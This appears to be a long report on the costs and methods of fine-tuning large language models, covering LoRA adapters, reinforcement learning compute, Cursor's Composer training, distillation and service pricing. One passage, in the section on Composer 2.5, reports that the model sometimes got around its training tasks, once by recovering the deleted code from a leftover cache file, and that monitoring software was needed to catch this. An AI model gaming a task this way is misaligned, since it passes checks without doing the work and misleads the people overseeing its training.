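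Using less hardware doesn't necessarily mean less work for engineers. At first, Patronus AI's 4-bit model didn't fit in the available memory. Then the software loaded the adapter for the same block of experts onto every group of chips, without an error message. Finally, the model's rewards collapsed during training, and none of the standard remedies helped. The team fixed this by removing a regularization term, a penalty that is supposed to make training more stable.

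### How much an adapter can learn

The most thorough comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning is *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. For every combination of model, dataset and rank, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the best.

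The search for learning rates matters because the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning (9.8 times, in a fit to results from 14 models). An experiment that used the same rate for both methods would have put one of them at a disadvantage, which may explain some of the earlier disagreement about LoRA. Thinking Machines has no good explanation for this ratio. Its theory predicts that the ratio depends on the width of the model, but the measured ratio didn't vary with width.

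The researchers tested supervised fine-tuning on one dataset of instructions and another of worked reasoning. High-rank adapters improved at almost the same rate as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. They continued to learn after that point, but each further example improved them less.

How well an adapter works depends on which layers it covers. Hu and colleagues attached adapters only to the attention matrices, and many later projects did the same. On Llama 3.1 8B, Thinking Machines found that an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than one with 240 million on the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the model's weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are in those layers, so a team can't simply leave the experts out to keep the adapter small.

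On 10,000 reasoning examples, increasing the batch size (the number of examples a model processes between two updates) hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help. The researchers suspect that a product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the difference may not matter much on a few chips. It could matter more on a large cluster, where a small batch may leave many chips underused.

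In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of mathematics problems, and both methods reached the same peak accuracy, within the noise. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included a lot of mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. A larger experiment with Qwen3 8B on harder problems also gave nearly identical learning curves for all ranks and for full fine-tuning.

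### One bit per rollout

Schulman and colleagues had expected the result for rank 1, because reinforcement learning gives a model very little information. In the usual policy-gradient methods, the update from each rollout is a direction multiplied by a number called the advantage. The direction is the change in the weights that would make the model's answer more probable, and it depends only on the model and the answer. The advantage measures how much better the answer scored than the model's other attempts, and it is the only part of the update that contains new information about the task. If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, or about one bit when an answer is either right or wrong.

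A supervised fine-tuning example contains roughly one bit per token, so a thousand-token example contains about a thousand times as much information as a rollout of the same length.

In one of the mathematics experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per attempt, it had 320,000 bits to learn. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, and earlier research suggests a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter had room for nearly 19 times as much information as the training could provide. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million rollouts, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results.

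The same calculation roughly estimates the rank needed for supervised training. A dataset of 100 million tokens contains at most about 100 million bits, which would take 50 million parameters to store, or a rank of about 17 on the same model. The required rank is probably lower, since a model doesn't have to memorize every token to learn a task. Continued pretraining on 10 billion tokens would require a rank of about 1,700, and the adapter would have more than half as many parameters as the model, so adapters are a poor choice for adding large amounts of new text.

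The argument shows that an adapter has enough room for what it needs to learn, but not that training will find the right values. One bit is a maximum, since the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. The estimate applies only to policy-gradient methods. A method that also trained the model to predict what happens after each of its actions could extract much more information from a rollout.

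### Repeating the experiments

Thinking Machines sells LoRA training as a service, so independent results are important. In *Practical LoRA Research*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2025) trained Qwen3 4B to write clinical notes, using between 1,000 and 30,000 examples. They had another model grade the notes instead of relying only on training loss, which Schulman's team used for supervised learning. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning at every dataset size, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples.

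The capacity rule comes close to predicting this. 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each contain at most 30 million bits, which would take 15 million parameters to store. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 2 million, so the rule implies a rank of 7 or 8. The close match may be partly luck. Kirkby and O'Neill also give an estimate that counts only about 200 tokens per example, which would require a rank of less than 2. They also found no sharp limit, as each doubling of the rank reduced the loss by a similar small amount.

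Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret*, named after the original, reports that in reinforcement learning a rank-1 adapter on a 3B model reached the same rewards as full fine-tuning over 500 steps and used much less memory. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small amounts of data with Qwen3 4B, and that LoRA's best learning rate was again about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

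The engineer kalomaze got less consistent results in *RL Learning with LoRA*. Rank 1 was enough to teach a 4B model to keep a growing list of names in alphabetical order, although full fine-tuning did slightly better. When the task was to reorder the shuffled steps of a process, ranks 1 and 4 were clearly behind ranks 16 and 64 after 100 updates. The gaps were even wider in mathematics. Rewards were still rising when the runs ended, so the low ranks may only have needed more time. That would fit the capacity argument, but slower learning costs more for a team that rents chips by the hour.

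A higher rank can also fail completely. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems. With 64 rollouts per update, accuracy was between 76% and 79% for ranks 1 to 32. It then fell to 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. Larger batches made the problem worse:

| Rank | 64 rollouts per update | 128 rollouts per update | 256 rollouts per update |
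|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

Each run went through the problems once, so the larger batches also meant fewer updates (674, 337 and 168). The smaller number of updates probably explains much of the decline at rank 8, but not the collapse at rank 64, which happened again when the researchers repeated those runs with a different random seed. Increasing the attempts per problem from 8 to 16 raised accuracy at rank 256 only to 6.6%.

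Thinking Machines had used the same base model at rank 128 without such a collapse. The most important difference may be that Schulman's team searched for the best learning rate at each rank, while Kazakov and Javat used one recipe for all ranks. They accept that tuning each rank separately could change the point of failure. But tuning may not fully solve the problem. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping chose the best learning rate for each rank and still saw accuracy decline once the adapter had changed the model's weights beyond a certain point. Their models were RoBERTa classifiers, which are far smaller and older, so it is unclear how well this result applies to current language models.

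None of this contradicts the claim that low ranks are enough for reinforcement learning. In Kazakov and Javat's main experiment, rank 1 scored 79.3% and full fine-tuning 77.3%, a difference well within the variation between random seeds. In practice, a team shouldn't choose a very high rank just to be safe. Kazakov and Javat suggest DoRA and QuanTA, two variants of LoRA that restrict the form of the update and stayed stable over a wider range of settings. In the full version of *Structure Over Scale*, full fine-tuning averaged 73% over three seeds and the variants averaged 74% and 75%, with a spread of 8 to 11 points. These results are better described as about equal, although the paper's conference abstract claimed that such variants consistently outperform full fine-tuning.

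### Adapters for trillion-parameter models

All of these comparisons used small models, because few teams can afford to fine-tune a very large one both ways. In *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*, Songlin Jiang (2026) puts the minimum for full-parameter reinforcement learning on Kimi K2 at 288 A100 chips with 80 GB each, 256 for training and 32 for generating rollouts. This figure assumes 16-bit weights, short texts and no use of the servers' ordinary memory. Mind Lab, a company Jiang works with, trained a LoRA adapter for the same model on 64 H800s.

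KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1* reports Mind Lab's claim that it got results close to those of full-parameter training with about 10% of the usual resources. But 64 chips are 22% of 288, so the 10% must be relative to some larger setup. By Jiang's figures, the number of chips fell by a factor of four or five, and moving optimizer data off the chips would narrow the gap further.

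There is also little evidence at this size that an adapter matches full fine-tuning. Mind Lab's technical report, *MinT* (2026), shows the adapter's rewards rising on a countdown task, a type of arithmetic puzzle, but does not compare them with a full fine-tuning run on K2. A stronger demonstration used 48 chips to train and run an adapter for a smaller model, Qwen3 235B, which reached a peak accuracy of 97% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

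LMSYS tested its 12-hour K3 run on the same 30 problems. Accuracy rose from 43.3% to 76.7% in 60 updates and was still climbing at the end, which shows that adapter training works on a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. It's unclear how much mathematics the model learned. The test counted any answer longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish sooner. By the one-bit argument, the run's 3,840 rollouts contained at most about 3,840 bits of information, which is very little for 24 billion trainable parameters. That seems more likely to be enough to change a habit than to teach a large body of new knowledge.

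The run also shows a practical advantage of LoRA in reinforcement learning. With full fine-tuning, the software has to send all the weights to the copy of the model that generates rollouts after every update, and compress them again if that copy runs in 4 bits. LMSYS sent only the adapter, so the 4-bit weights stayed in place for all 12 hours. The difference between the training copy's predictions and the rollout copy's didn't grow during the run.

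### Many adapters on one server

Adapters can share a server because the program can calculate Wx, the output of the original matrix, the same way for every customer. It then adds (α/r)BAx, using that customer's A and B. One batch can include requests for dozens of different adapters. Two fully fine-tuned models have no W in common, so each needs its own copy in memory. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up 354 GB with LoRA and 35 TB with full fine-tuning.

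Serving a K3 adapter takes only part of a server, while each fully fine-tuned version takes a whole one. Even in 4 bits, a full version needs at least eight B300s. At $10.85 per chip per hour, these cost about $62,000 a month, regardless of how many requests customers send.

A team can also add BA to W permanently. The adapter then adds no computation when the model runs, but it can no longer share a copy of the base model with other adapters. In Mind Lab's tests, a separate adapter generated text at 76% of the speed of a merged model on Qwen3 4B and at 83% on Qwen3 30B. But creating and loading a merged version of the 4B model took 72 seconds, while loading an adapter took 0.04 seconds.

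*MinT* also tests how many adapters can share one base model. Mind Lab created a million rank-1 adapters for Qwen3 30B and served some of them from one group of four chips. The group could use 64 different adapters in one batch and keep several hundred more in ordinary memory. With 64 adapters already loaded, every request got its first token within five seconds at two requests per second, but only 72% did at four per second.

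Loading new adapters was the main difficulty. They load one after another, at about 1.4 seconds each, so when 16 customers arrived together, the last waited 23 seconds. Customers whose adapters were already loaded also had to wait longer. For the slowest 5% of their requests, the wait for a first token rose from at least half a second to at least 21 seconds when 16 new adapters arrived. Much of the loading time was spent handling 37,248 separate small matrices per adapter, and packing these into 672 larger blocks made loading more than eight times faster. Mind Lab now loads new adapters gradually in the background before customers can use them, which took almost seven minutes for a group of 32.

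Higher-rank adapters are larger, so fewer can share a server. The rank-32 adapter for K3 would take up about 49 GB in 16 bits, so a server of eight B300s might hold ten of them next to the 4-bit model, and fewer once it reserves memory for users' conversations. A rank-1 adapter of the same design would take up 1.5 GB. Low ranks, which are enough for most reinforcement learning, therefore help more in serving than in training, where the adapter is a small part of the total.

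Customers can also share hardware for training. Mind Lab's system keeps the original model loaded and swaps only the adapters and their optimizer data. While one customer's job is waiting for rollouts or tests, another can use the chips. Three reinforcement learning jobs on Qwen3 4B took 29 minutes this way instead of 51, without raising peak memory use. Three jobs on Qwen3 30B took 117 minutes instead of 169.

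A customer can update the model by replacing the adapter file and undo a bad update by loading the previous file. But an adapter works only with the exact weights it was trained on, so a customer who moves from K2 to K3 has to train a new one from the original data.

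## Why reinforcement learning costs more than training on examples

An adapter reduces the memory that reinforcement learning needs, but the model still has to generate its own answers, usually many per task. As a result, each task takes tens to hundreds of times as much chip time as in supervised fine-tuning, and at least one large project seems to have used more chip time on reinforcement learning than on pretraining.

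### One training step

Each step starts with a batch of tasks. A spreadsheet supplier might draw 64 broken files from its collection, send them to the machines that run the current model, and have the model try each repair 32 times. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random.

The cost of scoring depends on the task. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem for almost nothing. Coding attempts need somewhere to run, so Cursor uses virtual machines that can each hold a full development environment. Each of its clusters can start more than 500 of these machines per second. If no program can score an attempt, another language model has to grade it, which adds the cost of that model's tokens.

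The training program then turns the scores into advantages. In GRPO, a common method, the advantage of an attempt is

A = (r − μ)/σ,

where r is its score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. If every attempt gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the cost of generating the group is wasted. This happens a lot with very hard tasks. If a model solves a task once in 100 tries, a group of 32 attempts contains no success about 72% of the time. Teams can generate spare groups and discard the useless ones, but *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the open models of the Allen Institute for AI, notes that an earlier version of this remedy generated three times as many prompts as each batch used.

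Next, the training chips run the forward and backward passes over the attempts, at the usual 6N FLOP per token. Finally, the software sends the new weights to the machines that generate text, about a terabyte per step before compression for a trillion-parameter model. The next step needs fresh attempts because the old ones show the mistakes the model made before the update.

Generating answers usually takes the most time in a training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long answers, over 90% of the step. The paper's own measurements were lower, at 49% for fairly short answers and 58% for longer ones. All these figures are for synchronous training, in which each stage waits for the one before it to finish.

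### Why generation uses chips badly

During generation, a chip spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, so generation costs more than you would expect from the arithmetic alone. The arithmetic is only the forward pass, which takes 2N FLOP per token, a third of what training needs.

When a chip generates a single answer, it reads every active weight for each token and uses each weight for only two operations. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit weights, which allows 3.4 trillion operations per second, about a third of 1% of its rated speed. During training, the chip can use each weight it reads for thousands of tokens because the whole text is known in advance. In generation, each token depends on the one before, so the chip can reuse a weight only across different answers, and it would need to generate about 300 at once to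 come near its rated speed.

A mixture-of-experts model needs many more answers in progress at once. Each expert in Kimi K2 handles on average one token in 48, so the cluster must work on about 14,000 answers at once for every expert to receive 300 tokens at a time. The chips must also store and reread a record of each answer's earlier tokens, which limits how many long answers fit in memory.

Attempts also differ in length, so towards the end of a synchronous step, most of the chips are idle while a few long attempts finish. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the generation for Cursor, estimates in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that synchronous training leaves half the capacity idle. Cursor's system instead runs generation and training continuously. Some attempts therefore come from weights that are several updates old, which makes the training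 signal less accurate. To reduce this problem, Cursor replaces the weights in the middle of an attempt, so that the later tokens come from a newer version.

Not everyone agrees on how much of the cost is unavoidable. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that it is a "myth" that generation needs far more computation than training, and blamed poorly optimized open-source software. Cassano said that with perfect software, generation would need a third as many chips as training, which is the ratio of 2N to 6N.

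Published figures are far from that. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the *Olmo 3* team used 20 servers for generation and 8 for training, and the training servers spent 75% of their time waiting for data. *Olmo 3* puts the computation for generation at about 5 times that for training, though the ratio should perhaps be 10, because eight servers working a quarter of the time do the work of two. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it gives a ratio of 14. The team used open-source software and didn't try to speed up the training side, so Cassano's explanation may well apply. It is less convincing for Beam, Reflection's 501-billion-parameter model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company could assign up to 8,576 chips to generation and 1,920 to training, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Cassano didn't give the split for Cursor's own run.

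### An example with 10,000 tasks

Suppose a team trains Kimi K2 on 10,000 tasks, with 32 rollouts per task and 5,000 tokens per rollout. The model generates 1.6 billion tokens. The table compares the cost of this run with the cost of one pass of supervised training on 10,000 written answers of the same length, at the H100 price and speed used earlier. The low estimate for generation assumes it runs at half the speed of training, and the high estimate assumes it takes five times as many GPU-hours as training, as in *Olmo 3*.

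| Work on Kimi K2 | Tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours | Chip rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 50 million | 9.6 × 10^18 | 6.7 | $20 |
| Training on the rollouts | 1.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^20 | 213 | $640 |
| Generating the rollouts, low estimate | 1.6 billion | 1.0 × 10^20 | 142 | $427 |
| Generating the rollouts, high estimate | 1.6 billion | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1,067 | $3,200 |

Reinforcement learning costs $1,067 or $3,840 in total, which is 53 or 192 times as much as supervised training. The number of attempts accounts for a factor of 32, and generating them multiplies that by 1.7 or 6. The ratio would be higher if the written answers were short, as people's answers often are. If they were 500 tokens each, supervised training would cost $2.

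These amounts are still small, but they grow quickly as rollouts get longer. Coding agents can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens in one attempt. At 200,000 tokens per rollout, the same 10,000 tasks would cost between $43,000 and $154,000, not counting the extra arithmetic for attention, which is considerable at that length.

The comparison leaves out the cost of the written answers. If people write 10,000 answers at $10 each, that adds $100,000 and makes the supervised project far more expensive than the reinforcement learning project in the original example. Reinforcement learning avoids that cost, so when a program can do the scoring, it may be cheaper overall despite the extra chip time.

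*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates prices for each stage of training a 4-billion-parameter model on rented A100 chips. It puts pretraining at about 8 cents per million tokens. At that rate, training on a supervised example of 250 tokens costs about $0.00002. The paper prices a reinforcement learning prompt, with 8 rollouts of 512 tokens, at $0.0005, about 25 times as much in chip time. It lists a supervised example at $0.0002, which would make the ratio only 2.5. But that is the price of having a large model write the example, and doesn't include training on it.

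The price for writing the example also seems too low. At the quoted rate of $2.40 per million tokens, 250 tokens cost $0.0006, but the formula Haupt and colleagues use gives about a third of that. At the higher price, an example written by a model costs slightly more than a reinforcement learning prompt.

A team wants to know how much it costs to improve a model, rather than the cost per prompt. Haupt and colleagues combined their prices with the test results of 4-billion-parameter models that had received different amounts of each kind of training. Supervised training was the cheapest way to raise the score on half of the test questions, reinforcement learning on a third, and more pretraining on 14%. Those shares depend on the doubtful price for examples, but they suggest that reinforcement learning can cost less per point gained even though it costs more per prompt.

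### A test of OpenAI's two services

Customers of a fine-tuning service have seen even larger price differences. In *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, written for the software company TensorZero, Jesson tried OpenAI's reinforcement and supervised fine-tuning on three tasks in September 2025.

In the first task, the model had to pick out the names of people, places and organizations from short texts. Reinforcement fine-tuning on 10 examples improved the results but cost $65.07, of which $50 was for training and $15.07 for a model that graded the answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples cost $0.09, or 723 times less. Supervised fine-tuning on all the available examples cost $0.41 and gave better results than reinforcement fine-tuning.

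Reinforcement fine-tuning did best on a set of command-line programming tasks, where training on two conversations cost $168.57 and clearly improved the model. Supervised training cost $0.70 but made its model worse. In customer service, Jesson paid $201.85 for reinforcement fine-tuning on two conversations, but the resulting model did worse than the original, and supervised training did better.

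The test is better evidence about prices than about methods. Jesson trained o4-mini with reinforcement learning and GPT-4.1 mini on examples, so some of the differences in quality may come from the models. The training sets were tiny, and the cost ruled out a search for better settings, so poor configuration may explain the failure in customer service. According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, customers paid for supervised training by the token and for reinforcement learning by the hour, at $100 an hour for o4-mini. That would rent about 33 H100s for an hour, which is a lot for a job with two examples per update.

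Larger jobs would narrow the gap somewhat. Jesson estimates that reinforcement fine-tuning would have cost $134.35 on all 127 name-finding examples, or 328 times the supervised price, and $10,591 on the full customer-service set. Few people will be able to repeat the test, because OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users.

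### How Cursor trained Composer 2

The best-documented commercial project on a trillion-parameter model is Composer 2, which Cursor released in March 2026. Cursor compared several base models on their knowledge of code and their ability to track a program's state, and chose Kimi K2.5. It then continued pretraining the model on B300 chips, mostly with texts of 32,000 tokens and then, for a shorter period, with texts of 256,000. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the amount of text was almost on the scale of pretraining.

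Reinforcement learning came next, and it updated all of the model's weights instead of training an adapter. The tasks imitated real sessions in Cursor's editor, used the same tools, and could take around 50 turns. The model made a fixed number of attempts at each task and never trained on the same task twice. A step took between 5 and 15 minutes.

The training ran on one cluster, but Cursor spread the generation over several others in the United States and Europe, because a single cluster large enough for everything is hard to find. In all, Cursor used AI chips in three regions and ran the coding environments on ordinary processors in four. When few customers were using the previous model, Composer 1.5, the company borrowed some of the chips that served it.

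Running generation and training in separate programs causes a problem in mixture-of-experts models. K2.5's router picks 8 of 384 experts in each layer, and a tiny rounding difference between the two programs can change which experts it picks. The training program would then adjust an expert that had no part in the answer. Cursor's software therefore records which experts handled each token and, with a few exceptions, uses the same ones in training.

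Composer 2.5 followed in May, trained from the same Kimi checkpoint. By then, most of the existing tasks had become too easy to teach the model much. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a run with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In these tasks, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to restore it so that the program's tests pass. The model sometimes got around the task, once by working out the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Cursor needed monitoring software to catch such cases, which is another cost that supervised training mostly avoids.

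The scores rose with each version:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | |
| CursorBench v3.1 (harder tasks) | | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |

The jump from 36.0 to 61.3 is on Cursor's own benchmark, which is built from its engineers' work, and the company designed the training to resemble that work. A firm wants fine-tuning to bring this kind of improvement, but the benchmark doesn't measure general programming ability. Gains are smaller on the public tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot reports 73.0 for K2.5 in its own setup, which would leave Composer 2 ahead by less than a point. The gain on Terminal-Bench is better supported, since Moonshot's own figure for K2.5 is only 50.8.

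### More computation than the base model

Cursor has said that most of the computation spent on these models is its own. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, wrote in a post of 20 March 2026, which Dataconomy reproduces, that only about a quarter of the computation spent on the final Composer 2 model came from the base. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users had just discovered that Composer 2 was built on a Kimi model, which the launch announcement hadn't mentioned. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's product page, *Composer*, gives the company's share as 85%.

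Both figures come from a company with an incentive to report high numbers, and it gave no FLOP or GPU-hour counts for either. Moonshot confirmed at the time, in a statement quoted in Willison (2026), that Cursor had added continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training", but it didn't say what share of the compute each used.

The statements allow a rough estimate of Cursor's compute costs. Pretraining K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, worth $6.2 million at the earlier price. If that was a quarter of the total for Composer 2, Cursor's part was 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $19 million. For Composer 2.5, a share of 85% implies 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or $35 million. The real amounts are probably higher, because K2.5 had more training than K2 and generation costs more per FLOP than training. The split between reinforcement learning and continued pretraining is unknown.

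Reflection's figures for Beam allow a more direct comparison. The company pretrained the model, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 750,000 GPU-hours on GB300 chips at the speed the Megatron Core engineers reached. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, reinforcement learning used 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, in which the model produced over 100 million rollouts. If all the chips ran throughout, reinforcement learning used 7.1 million GPU-hours, more than nine times as many as pretraining. Even if pretraining ran at only a third of the assumed speed, reinforcement learning used about three times as many GPU-hours. At the B300 price, it would have cost $77 million, or about 77 cents per rollout, though a company that rents 10,000 chips surely pays less per hour.

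Counted in FLOP, fine-tuning might take less computation than pretraining. Reflection's abstract doesn't give the average length of a rollout, but if it were 30,000 tokens, generating and training on 100 million rollouts would take 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of what pretraining took. A share of "computation" therefore depends heavily on the unit, and Cursor hasn't said which one it used. The budget depends on chip time, and by that measure fine-tuning can cost more than building the base model. A team that downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for the pretraining, so nearly all its spending on chips goes to fine-tuning.

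Developers have a reason to keep paying for more reinforcement learning, because Reflection reports that Beam's abilities kept improving with it and showed no sign of levelling off.

### Grading every token

A cheaper method is available if another model already has the skill. In on-policy distillation, the model in training, called the student, makes its own attempts as in reinforcement learning, but a second model, the teacher, grades every token. The advantage of a token is

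log π_teacher − log π_student,

the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give it after the same preceding text. If a student goes wrong in the third step of a spreadsheet repair, ordinary reinforcement learning reports only that the final columns don't add up. The teacher gives a low probability to the tokens with which the mistake began, so training can correct that step directly. The student gets information from every token, instead of about one bit per rollout.

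Grading also takes little compute. The teacher generates no text, so it can process the whole attempt in a single forward pass, as in training. It can also grade unfinished attempts, so short or partial rollouts are enough.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* claims a saving of 50 to 100 times over reinforcement learning. In the experiment behind this figure, the researchers first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning for 70 steps. They then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model, which reached the same level in fewer than 10 steps, with shorter texts and smaller batches. The figure covers only this second stage and leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. Anyone who needs only one such model would still have to train the teacher, and so would save nothing by copying it.

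Comparisons with an independent teacher give smaller savings. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Qwen3's developers, who tried both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation on an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth as many, and reached 74.4%. In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab raised a similar model from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It calculates that supervised training on a teacher's answers would have needed 9 times as much computation, or 30 times if the teacher first had to write them. Both estimates extrapolate from training on 400,000 examples to training on 2 million, which nobody ran.

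A tenfold saving would cut the low estimate for the 10,000 tasks from $1,067 to about $107, still five times the price of supervised training. The team would also have to keep the teacher in memory, which for a very large model takes at least one more server. The team needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student chose, so a closed model that returns only text can't be the teacher.

The teacher has to be better than the student at the skill being taught, but it doesn't have to be a larger model. Reflection trained separate versions of Beam for different skills, then used on-policy distillation to combine them into one. An earlier version of a model can also be used as the teacher to restore a behavior the model has lost. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used the model as its own teacher. When an attempt contained a call to a tool that didn't exist, the software inserted a reminder of the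 available tools at that point, and Cursor trained the model without the reminder to match the probabilities it produced with the reminder.

Such a hint works only for mistakes that the model can correct once someone points them out. If no available model has a skill yet, a model must learn it by trial and error, and the first developer to teach it pays the full cost of reinforcement learning.

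## Service prices and the full budget of a project

Several companies now charge for training by the token, so a firm with no chips of its own can fine-tune a trillion-parameter model for a few hundred dollars. But keeping a private copy of a very large model running can cost $1.5 million a year. In the best-documented project with a published budget, the final training run was about 1% of the spending.

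### List prices

Thinking Machines Lab sells LoRA training through a service called Tinker, which does the computation on the company's own copy of the model. The company opened Tinker to everyone in December 2025 and added the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking at the same time, according to its announcement, *Tinker*. Fireworks, which ran the generation for Cursor's Composer 2, sells a similar service. The table combines the Tinker prices that took effect on 17 July 2026, from Huynh's *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026), with Fireworks' prices as of 23 November.

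| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Service | Price per million training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | Tinker | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | 3 billion | Tinker | $1.18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | Tinker | $4.10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 17 billion | Tinker | $6.60 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | Tinker | $5.48 |
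| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Tinker | $4.84 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | 3 billion | Fireworks | $2.14 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Fireworks | $32.55 |

A third service, Together AI, charges by model size bracket. According to CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing*, LoRA training on 30 May 2026 cost $0.48 per million tokens for models of up to 16 billion parameters, $1.50 for 17 to 69 billion, and $2.90 for 70 to 100 billion.

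On Tinker, Kimi K2.6 costs 11 times as much per token as Qwen3-8B, although it has only four times as many active parameters. The price rises 74-fold from the cheapest row of the table to the most expensive, while the arithmetic per token rises 13-fold and the memory 350-fold. It makes sense for the price increase to fall between the other two, because a provider needs enough chips to hold the whole model even when few customers are using it. Part of the 74-fold increase comes from comparing two companies. Fireworks charges 1.8 times as much as Tinker for the same 35-billion-parameter model, perhaps because Fireworks accepts longer texts. Adjusted for that difference, the increase would be about 41-fold.

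Tinker's prices for mixture-of-experts models only loosely follow the number of active parameters, although Huynh writes that Tinker sets prices by that number. The Qwen model with 17 billion active parameters costs more than the Nemotron model with 55 billion. Competition also seems to affect prices. For Qwen 3.8 27B, Fireworks charges $4.103 per million tokens for training and $5.595 for generation, the same prices Tinker charges for an earlier Qwen model of the same size.

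All these prices are well above the chip rent for the arithmetic alone. Training on 100 million tokens costs $44 on the 8B model, compared with $10 in chip rent, and $3,255 on K3, compared with $130.

The earlier reinforcement learning job of 10,000 tasks would cost about $16,500 on K2.6. It would generate 1.6 billion tokens at $5.49 per million and train on them at $4.84 per million. Supervised training on 10,000 written answers would cost $242. On K3, the reinforcement learning job would cost about $95,000 and the supervised job about $1,600. Tinker's July increase raised generation prices by about 50% and most training prices by only 10%, so it mainly affected customers who use reinforcement learning.

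OpenAI charges for reinforcement fine-tuning by time instead, at the $100 an hour mentioned earlier for o4-mini, so difficult problems cost more because the model takes longer over them. It bills only for time spent generating attempts, grading them, updating the model's weights and running the customer's own validation tests. In OpenAI's example, a job takes six hours and the customer pays $400 for four of them. The other two hours, which are free, are spent checking the data, waiting for a machine, loading the weights and testing the finished model for safety. If a job crashes after three hours and the last checkpoint was at two, the customer pays for two.

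### Renting chips instead

A team that rents chips pays for all of those hours. Its real cost per million tokens is

hourly rent ÷ (millions of tokens per hour × share of the time the chips are working).

Huynh, whose employer rents out GPUs, estimates that an older A100 chip rented at $1.30 an hour can train an adapter for an 8B model on 14 million tokens an hour. If the chip runs constantly, that is $0.09 per million tokens, about a fifth of Tinker's price. If it runs only a tenth of the time, because the team is fixing code or away, the cost is $0.93, twice Tinker's price. Huynh puts the break-even point at 40 to 50% use, but these figures imply about 21%. For a small model, then, renting a chip can be cheaper than Tinker even if the team isn't especially efficient, provided its software already works.

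Idle time matters much more with a very large model. The cluster of 96 B300 chips described earlier costs just over $1,000 an hour. Fireworks would charge $3,255 to fine-tune K3 on 100 million tokens, which is enough to rent the cluster for about three hours. The computation takes nine minutes, but the team also has to load several terabytes of weights, diagnose any failed attempts and save the result, and these steps can take far longer. A service is therefore probably cheaper for an occasional small update.

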